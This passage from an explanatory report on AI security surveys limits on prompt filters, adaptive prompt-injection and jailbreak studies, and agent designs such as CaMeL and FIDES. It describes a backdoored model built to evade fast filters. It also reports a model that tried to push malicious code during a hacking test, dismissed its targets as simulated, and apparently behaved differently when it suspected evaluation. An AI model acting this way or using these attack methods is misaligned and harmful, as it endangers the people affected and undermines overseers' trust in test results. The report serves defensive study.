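The arithmetic holds only if p is above zero. Experience suggests that it usually is, but doesn't rule out a better filter that would bring it to zero. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model it guards can do this. Real filters usually run faster than the model, since a large filter would add delay and cost. Llama Guard 4, a recent filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

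The theorem starts with any source of innocent prompts, G, that is varied enough and whose prompts the filter has to accept. It states that there exist a source of hostile prompts, G′, and a model, M′, with three features:

- Prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful output.
- M′ behaves normally on almost all prompts from G.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ and prompts from G with more than a tiny advantage over guessing.

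*Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) defines "much faster" precisely. If the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t to the power ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half and t a million, the filters would take well under a thousand steps.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of time, even with many computers working in parallel. The classic version uses repeated squaring. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 after each squaring. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and 1,024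 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

If the puzzle uses huge prime numbers instead of 7 and 11, and requires millions of squarings, its creator still has the shortcut, but cryptographers know of no fast way for anyone else to skip the squarings on an ordinary computer. They conjecture that none exists. Quantum computers would break this version, but they may not break some other constructions.

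The proof hides a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle. A program that generates text uses random numbers to choose its words. G′ replaces those numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted instruction, both disguised to look random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. The model M′ is built to recover the numbers from the text, solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and follow it. A filter that runs much faster than M′ doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. Since it has to accept the innocent prompts, it accepts the hostile ones too.

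The theorem shows only that models like M′ exist. Gluch and colleagues stress that M′ is a malicious wrapper around an honest model, and that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model can be broken. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore overstates the result.

Ball and colleagues reply that if an outside body imposes a filter without seeing inside the model, the filter has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule it out. This is convincing for a regulator, or for anyone who suspects that the model is hostile. A company that filters prompts for a model it trained honestly has less reason to worry, unless training has produced a mode of behaviour that the company doesn't know about.

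The theorem also doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model. Gluch and colleagues think such filters would help little, because people could use a trustworthy one in place of the model, and an untrustworthy one would pose the same problem as the model.

A second theorem by Ball and colleagues concerns filters that read the model's output, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients, because an output filter for easily recognised harm is easy to build.

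Other proofs attempt broader conclusions, with varying success. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic, to argue that any fixed set of guardrails misses some hostile prompt. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced in June 2026 that no AI system's guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. The proof does not fully support that claim, because the truth it shows to be unprovable concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, and Vassilev does not explain how to get from there to a prompt that beats a filter.

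*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives reason to doubt the sweeping version of this argument. It proves that if a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect guard exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as one forbidding any program that would ever perform a harmful action. But real outputs have a maximum length, so the set of forbidden texts is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, though there may be no practical way to build it.

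Amer and colleagues also warn against relying on a low average error. Suppose that 1% of a system's uses are hostile, that half of those get a forbidden output past the guard, and that each such output does £10,000 of damage. The expected loss is then at least £50 per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary traffic.

A simpler argument in *Conflux* (2026) doesn't rely on cryptography or Gödel. It concerns defences that follow fixed rules and see only the user's request and what the model sees. Two situations can look identical to such a defence even though an action is authorised in only one of them. For example, the address in Anna's meeting notes might belong to Tom or to a stranger. The defence has to give the same answer in both cases, so it either lets the contract go to the stranger or stops Anna from sending it to Tom. Making the defence cleverer doesn't help, because the information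 it needs is in the company directory, which it can't see.

### When the argument fails

An imperfect defence can still be good enough, because the argument's other premises may be false. The attacker may get few attempts, for example because he has to be physically present or has only one chance to edit the notes. Attempts may also be risky. Suppose that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, and that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. He then has only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding from that account, however many attempts he plans. Detection helps more here than a small improvement in the filter would, provided that somebody responds in time. But the attacker can open new accounts, and with 35 of them his chance rises to about 50%. He can also avoid the risk altogether by practising on his own copy of the system.

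Attempts may also cost more than a breach is worth. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a game in which the defender commits to a defence and the attacker, who can see it, decides how much to spend searching for holes. The defender finds holes at rate m and, after a breach, repairs them at rate μ. A hole is worth v per day to the attacker while it lasts. Each unit of searching costs the attacker c and raises the rate of finding holes by r. Searching isn't worth the cost if m × μ is at least v × r / c.

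Suppose a hole is worth £10,000 a day to an attacker, and that £1,000 of searching raises his rate of discovery by 0.1 per day. The threshold is then 1. A defender who takes two days on average to find a hole and one day to repair a breach scores 0.5, so the attacker searches and gets in 29% of the time. If the defender halves the repair time, the score reaches 1 and the attacker stays away. This deterrence works without secrecy, but only if the attacker weighs the cost of searching against the gain. If the attacker's effort is fixed, as it might be for a government agency or a stubborn individual, faster repair shortens a breach without making it less likely.

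Defenders can also try to find the holes before attackers do. OpenAI describes a "rapid response loop" for its Atlas browser agent, in which the company's own automated attackers look for new prompt injections and developers train the model against what they find. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this can eventually close every hole under strict conditions: the number of holes is finite, each remaining hole has at least some fixed chance of being found in every round of testing, and every repair works and lasts. With 1,000 holes and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 1,150 rounds give a 99% chance that none is left.

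Blocking every attack takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair covers many related attacks. Suppose each round draws one of 1,000 possible attacks at random. If each repair blocks only the attack drawn, blocking them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29.

These conditions are hard to meet for language models. A repair that blocks one wording of an attack may not block paraphrases of it, and later training can undo earlier safety training. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds for this reason. The number of possible attacks also grows as developers give models longer contexts and more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the set of possible attacks keeps growing, each attack may eventually stop working even though there is always some other attack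 that works, which is all an attacker needs. Vassilev accepts this but still recommends constantly searching for attacks and updating defences, to make new attacks cost more than attackers can pay.

A single successful attack also doesn't always do lasting harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in systems with several agents, examines what recovery is possible after each defence fails. If Anna's assistant deletes a folder and the company has a backup that the assistant can't reach, the company loses an afternoon. For such actions a model-dependent defence may be adequate, because the total harm stays roughly proportional to the number of failures. A leaked contract is different, because the leak can't be undone once a stranger has read it. But if the mail server held every outgoing attachment for ten minutes, the email could still be stopped if Anna noticed the mistake or an alarm went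 off in that time.

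## Experiments on defences that rely on the model or on a learned filter

Test results for a model-dependent defence depend heavily on how hard the testers try to break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the twelve. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and they presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

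### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special symbols to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds text tuned by an algorithm to block jailbreaks. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Four are learned filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

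Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats the text as hostile. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON attributes the call to a hidden instruction.

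All the attacks follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best and uses the results to propose better ones. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would make the forbidden output more likely. They are still unreliable on text, and Nasr and colleagues used one only against RPO. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model earns a reward as its texts come closer to success, and it keeps training throughout the attack. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate texts and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 attempts per test case. The fourth method used human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

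The search needs a score that shows partial progress, like the clicks of the faulty lock in the password example. With only a record of whether each attempt succeeded, the search would be close to random guessing, so a separate model rated the attempts from 1 to 10.

Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO in 98% of cases and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on a standard benchmark, and evolutionary search raised it to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attack redirected the model to the attacker's task about as well as if there had been no defence. Secrecy gave MELON some protection. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of how MELON works, and in 95% when the attacking model had a full description, which is the case to assume under Kerckhoffs's principle.

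Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks, such as handling mail and calendars, and reads text that contains planted injections. The fixed attack in the table is a standard template included in the benchmark. The median covers only cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence added | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts needed |
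|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The two prompting defences barely reduced the agent's usefulness, but they delayed the attacker by only about one attempt. PIGuard did best, but the agent completed roughly half as many ordinary tasks with it, and a typical successful search still took only 46 attempts.

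Results were better with GPT-5 Mini, a newer model. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures too.

The human contestants did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The best individual succeeded in 75%. Single submissions often failed. With Spotlighting and GPT-5 Mini at low reasoning, only 0.4% worked. By the breach formula, about 250 independent attempts at that rate give a 63% chance of success, and a crowd of several hundred people can easily make that many.

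### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

The problem is clearest with GPT-5 Mini. With no added defence, the fixed attack never worked on this model, but the search succeeded in three quarters of cases. A developer could therefore add a useless filter, run the fixed test, and truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%.

The attacks in a fixed set worked on some earlier system and were not designed to break the new defence. Developers also tend to use known attacks when they design or train a defence, so the test mostly measures whether the defence recognises those attacks, while a real attacker can try others. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

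Image-recognition researchers had the same problem a decade earlier. They published many defences against subtly altered pictures, but variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. Training did make models meaningfully robust when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout the process, but only to the kinds of attack they included.

Part of the gap between the two rates arises because the fixed attack gets one try per case, while the search gets up to 800 and needs only one success. The comparison is fair only if attackers can retry easily. The search also received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not have. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They don't consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster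 of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day.

Automated attacks can also make a defence look weaker than it is. When a learned grader scores the attacks, an attacking model may find ways to score highly without achieving the attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

They left out CaMeL and similar designs, in which the agent's plan doesn't depend on untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases.

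### What fifteen attempts add

Even without hundreds of attempts, an attacker can do much better than a single-try test suggests. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model audits suppliers, and the attacker tries to get a particular supplier a score of at least 70. In another, the defender drafts replies to customers and must not reveal a referral code.

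Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones, as an assistant might when it opens a new email. The table shows the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All contests |
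|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

No attack succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 in the first round, but after fifteen rounds attackers had beaten each model in about one contest in eleven, and the overall success rate was still rising. If the attempts were independent, a first-round rate of 0.3% would lead to only about 4.7% after 15 rounds. That comparison is shaky because there were only three first-round successes, but a separate experiment gives better evidence that attackers learn. In three of the scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who couldn't see them won none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

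Memory helps the defender as well. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against defenders that started afresh each round, and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered the conversation. When Jain and colleagues also gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation, it won only 8. But the attacker often decides whether the defender can remember earlier attempts. An outsider who sends Anna's assistant 15 separate emails may well get a new session each time.

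Models differed widely in which attacks worked on them, which the averages don't show. In follow-up tests with 60 contests per model, Opus gave away a secret from its session in 30 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. But when the attacker faked a message from an authority to get a scientific paper accepted, the attack succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can choose an attack that works well against it, so the average rate tends to understate the danger.

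Working attacks can also be reused. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on other models in only 12%. This gives some support to layering defences that use different models. However, sequences that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, so the benefit depends on which models are combined.

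Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and got very different results. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in half of the AgentDojo cases within 13 attempts, while attackers won only 17% of the contests in 15 rounds. The tasks and the attackers were different, and an attacking model may refuse to try some strategies a person would use. An attack success rate therefore depends as much on the test as on the model, so applying it to another setting is risky.

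### Delay in hours and dollars

The time experts need to find a jailbreak is a more direct measure of delay. Red-teamers at UK AISI look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. They have found one in every system they have tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

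The time needed to jailbreak a model has risen sharply in some cases. For requests about biological misuse, one model took an expert 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. This is the often-cited increase of roughly 40-fold. The two figures measure slightly different work, because the expert used a publicly known weakness in the first test, whereas the second required a new jailbreak. The 10 minutes therefore don't include the time someone else spent discovering the weakness. The improvement is still real, because the developers had evidently blocked the easier method.

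Unlike a safe's rating, the seven hours apply only to the first attacker, since others can copy the jailbreak. The figure is also for an expert, and the institute thinks a novice would need far longer.

Developers achieved the gain by adding layers of protection, including training methods, faster repair of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These classifiers are learned filters that monitor conversations in real time according to written rules about what is allowed. Xander Davies leads the red team that tested the classifiers with Anthropic and reported attacks so that the company could fix them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he stresses that the protection is uneven. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours in biology and about ten minutes in other harmful categories. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five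 hours. He also says his team finds more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve, and he thinks the field is a long way from solving the problem.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak that gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no such jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Attackers can choose among models, so safeguards that are expensive to break on one model protect the public less when a similarly capable model is cheap to break.

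The $14,000 is a lower bound only for the attacks that FAR.AI tried. That amount would deter a curious teenager and probably many petty criminals, but is unlikely to deter a government. It also applies only to the model as it was in July. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and that the jailbreak has since been addressed.

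Delay of this kind can still be useful if somebody responds before it runs out. UK AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually become cheap and hard to safeguard everywhere. Strong safeguards on the leading models postpone this, and the institute calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use it to prepare, for example by repairing the software that the next generation of models will be able to attack.

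### Would robust models be enough?

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year suggests that making models more robust is worthwhile, and might even make limits outside them unnecessary. Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model, achieved the best result then seen on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Jain and colleagues added just one paragraph to the defenders' prompts, telling them to distrust late additions that contradict the main text, and attack success over six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios with faked authority, it fell from 23 wins in 90 contests to none, but leaks of session secrets did not fall.

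Such measures can leave a model almost as useful as before. In a small check, a model acting as judge rated 22 of 30 ordinary answers as helpful without the extra paragraph, and 23 of 30 with it. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which teams built defences around one small model, gpt-oss-20b. The organisers' basic defence lost 30% of its contests and one team's lost 8.5%, yet both handled about 97 or 98% of ordinary requests properly at the first attempt. The ordinary requests came from different scenarios, and possibly from different versions of the teams' entries, so the comparison is approximate. It still suggests that defences need not reduce usefulness as heavily as PIGuard and Protect AI's detector do.

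The best argument for model-level defence is that a model can judge meaning. If an outsider plants a wrong price in the notes, a rule that lets Anna's assistant email only Tom will not stop it from sending Tom a summary with that price. Ordinary software cannot easily tell that the summary is misleading, but a model that has read the contract might notice. Training and filters are also the main defence against jailbreaks that try to make a model produce forbidden text. Nasr and colleagues broke four filters but still call such filters useful as one limited part of a wider defence.

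A robust model may not be enough, partly because more intelligent models haven't reliably been more robust. UK AISI used data from a public attack competition to compare models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the progress in robustness to targeted investment by companies. This protection is strong in areas a company has worked on, such as biology, but an attacker can look for areas it hasn't.

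A model that resists prompt injection can still make bad decisions of its own. Mythos 5 had a record score against prompt injection, but during a hacking test in July 2026 it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, although nobody had injected an instruction to do so. UK AISI's (2026) account of the investigation calls for test environments that prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". For the same reason, Anna's company can leave the price in the summary to the model, but it is better to keep the list of people who may receive the contract in the mail server.

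### Tests that the model recognises

Developers who rely on a model's good behaviour need evidence that the model will also behave well outside tests. This evidence is getting weaker because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

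A model that considers whether it is being tested might behave just as it would otherwise. But a good result could then mean either that the model behaves well in general or that it behaves well when it thinks somebody is checking. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a violation. If the model treats them like ordinary work, the result excludes violation rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the developer trusts only the 4% of tests in which the model never raised the possibility of being tested, the remaining 40 exclude only rates above about 7%. Running more of the same tests would be slow because so few would count, and those few may be unusual in other ways.

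Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where this suspicion shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without this information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

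Testers can make their tests look more like real work, and UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployments. In a UK AISI evaluation, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI still could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected the result. Simulations have to become more realistic as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies.

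A model's suspicion that its situation isn't real can also make it behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said attacking would harm real people when asked directly. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence.

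Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either would explain the good test results, but only improved training would be a reason to expect the same behaviour outside tests.

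## Experiments on designs that treat the model as untrusted

A designer who can't establish how a model will behave can assume that any model reading untrusted text will follow whatever instructions it finds there, and then structure the agent so that the model can do little harm when it does. Since 2025, researchers have built several agents on this assumption and measured how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agents can still do.

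### Two models and an interpreter

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores what the quarantined model extracts under a name, which the privileged model can use without reading the stored text.

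Suppose Anna's mail assistant works this way, and the outsider has hidden text in the meeting notes telling the assistant to send the contract to a second address. The privileged model never receives the notes. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it can only produce text. The plan contains only one email, so the assistant doesn't send a second.

The outsider can still attack the address. The hidden text could tell the quarantined model to report a stranger's address as Tom's, and the plan would then run as written but mail the contract to the stranger. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Google DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw in his design.

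*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL. The privileged model turns Anna's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it, and values derived from it inherit those tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy.

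| Step in Anna's program | Result | What the tags record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the notes of the last meeting | Notes | Outsiders can edit this file |
| 2. Ask the quarantined model for Tom's address | Address | Derived from the notes |
| 3. Ask the quarantined model which document Tom wanted | Document name | Derived from the notes |
| 4. Fetch the document with that name | Contract | Chosen using the notes; Anna, Tom and the purchasing team may read it |
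| 5. Email the contract to the address | | The interpreter checks the policy before sending |

The mail policy might allow sending only to recipients the company already trusts. The stranger's address fails this check at step 5, so the interpreter stops and asks Anna, whatever else the outsider has written in the notes.

CaMeL limits where Anna's data can go but doesn't ensure that the data is correct, so some false values still pass its checks. The outsider could replace Tom's address with that of a colleague in purchasing who is allowed to read the contract but shouldn't have received it. He could also change the document name to that of another file Tom is allowed to read. If Anna had asked for a summary, the hidden text could make the quarantined model write a misleading one.

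### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the office benchmark, against 84% for an undefended agent. This modest loss depends heavily on how well the privileged model writes programs. When Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Twin Agent*, it completed 30.9% of tasks, against 61.9% for the undefended agent. They gave the privileged model three attempts at each program instead of the usual ten, but this explains little of the gap, since the CaMeL paper's figure for this model is about 35%. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 41.5% against the undefended agent.

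The difficulty arises partly because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. This works for Anna's request because the steps are predictable. If she instead says "do whatever Tom asks for in his last email", the steps are in the email, which the privileged model is not allowed to read.

Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. When a policy doesn't cover a case, the interpreter has to prompt the user for approval. Willison worries that people who are prompted constantly will approve everything. Claude Code users came close to doing so.

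### What "provable" covers

Researchers often call designs like CaMeL provably secure. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that "provably secure" can refer to. Control flow integrity means that untrusted text can't add, remove or reorder the agent's actions beyond what the plan provides for. Data flow security means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values those actions use. Separating the two models gives the first property. The second depends on the tags and policies, and covers only what the policies cover.

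A proof also needs an exact definition of a leak. Under the classical definition, nothing an attacker observes may depend on the user's private data, but a useful agent often breaks this rule on purpose, as Anna's does when it sends Tom the contract. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if anything an injection lets an attacker learn about the user's data could also have been learned from the reference agent with some input.

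Suppose an assistant sends Anna's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing extra, because a meeting request would have obtained it anyway. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password-reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code to anyone.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a check that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. With the fence, any plan is relatively secure whatever instructions the model obeys, provided that each injection triggers only one tool call and the moments at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. The theorem allows the attacker to see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies every logical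 step.

A fence would stop Anna's assistant from sending mail once it had opened the notes, so it could not do its job. This loss does not affect whether the assistant meets the definition of relative security, because the reference agent works under the same fence. A check that refuses every action also meets the definition.

Asking Anna for approval keeps the mail tool available, but the protection depends on what her click approves. If it approves "the next email", an injected email can go out first and use up the approval. If it approves one exact email, the injected one is blocked unless it is identical. Even then, Dongol shows that an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether a secret equals the approved text.

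The proofs don't cover mistakes by the model that writes the plan, or damage that leaks no information, such as deleting a folder. They also don't cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along, which is how most agents work.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the general rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to approach this, one of which CaMeL uses.

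| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Everything not on the list, and using one result to choose the next step | Nothing through data, since the model reads none |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Changing course because of what it reads | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
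| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into a small question per document | Get its own document misclassified |
| Two models | A privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads | Letting the planner see the text it is working with | Falsify the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could have foreseen when the program was written | Falsify values within the program |
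| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Answers that take account of the user's original wording | Influence the query itself |

Context minimisation is the only one of the six designs aimed mainly at a hostile user. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount, the model first turns the message into a database search for current offers. Software then deletes the message before the model writes the reply.

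Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent all harm, because harmless-looking commands can do harm with the wrong arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, an assistant that plans to search Anna's mail and send a reply could be made to search for something confidential and hide it in the reply using invisible characters.

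These limits are deliberate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, so they recommend building agents for narrower tasks. An assistant that only files invoices can work within a restrictive design pattern that would stop a general assistant from doing everything its user might ask.

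### Why labels spread

CaMeL's tags are a form of information flow control, in which software labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks actions that would break rules about those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on this principle at Microsoft. FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it.

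When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result's label carries the restrictions of both. If either piece is untrusted, so is the result. If Anna, Tom and Li may read the notes, and Anna, Tom and Omar may read the contract, only Anna and Tom may read a summary of both.

Software can trace which inputs affected which output in an ordinary program, but a language model mixes everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists tracing these flows through a model as an open research challenge. The safe rule is to give everything the model produces the labels of everything it has read so far. After the model reads one email from outside the company, all its later output is untrusted. After it reads one file shared only with Tom and another shared only with Li, nobody but Anna may receive anything it writes. The labels never become less strict automatically, so in a long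 session the agent tends to reach a point where almost every useful action breaks a rule.

In tests by Costa and colleagues using GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, adding labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent lowered its completion rate from 75% to 37% on general office tasks, from 99% to 38% on banking tasks and from 93% to 20% on tasks in the messaging service Slack.

FIDES slows the spread of strict labels by hiding data from the planning model, much as Willison's design does, but only when the data would make the context's label stricter. The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool, have a quarantined model process it, or open it and accept the stricter label. With checks on, FIDES completed 59% of the office tasks, 53% of the banking tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks. It completed only 41% of the travel tasks, against 73% for the ordinary agent with checks on, because many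 travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o handled the hidden values poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The policy checks in FIDES are essential if the planner can open hidden values. No attacks succeeded with the checks in place, but 21 succeeded without them, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent.

Many of the lost tasks would still fail with a better model. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Typically, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The user wants the agent to follow the payment instructions in the file, but so would an attacker who had planted them, and the label is "untrusted" in both cases.

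FIDES tracks only direct flows of data. If Anna tells her assistant to email a supplier only when the contract is worth more than £1 million, the supplier learns something about the contract's value from receiving the email, even if the text contains nothing secret. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) close this gap by labelling decisions as well. Every action that depends on a condition inherits the condition's label, so labels spread further.

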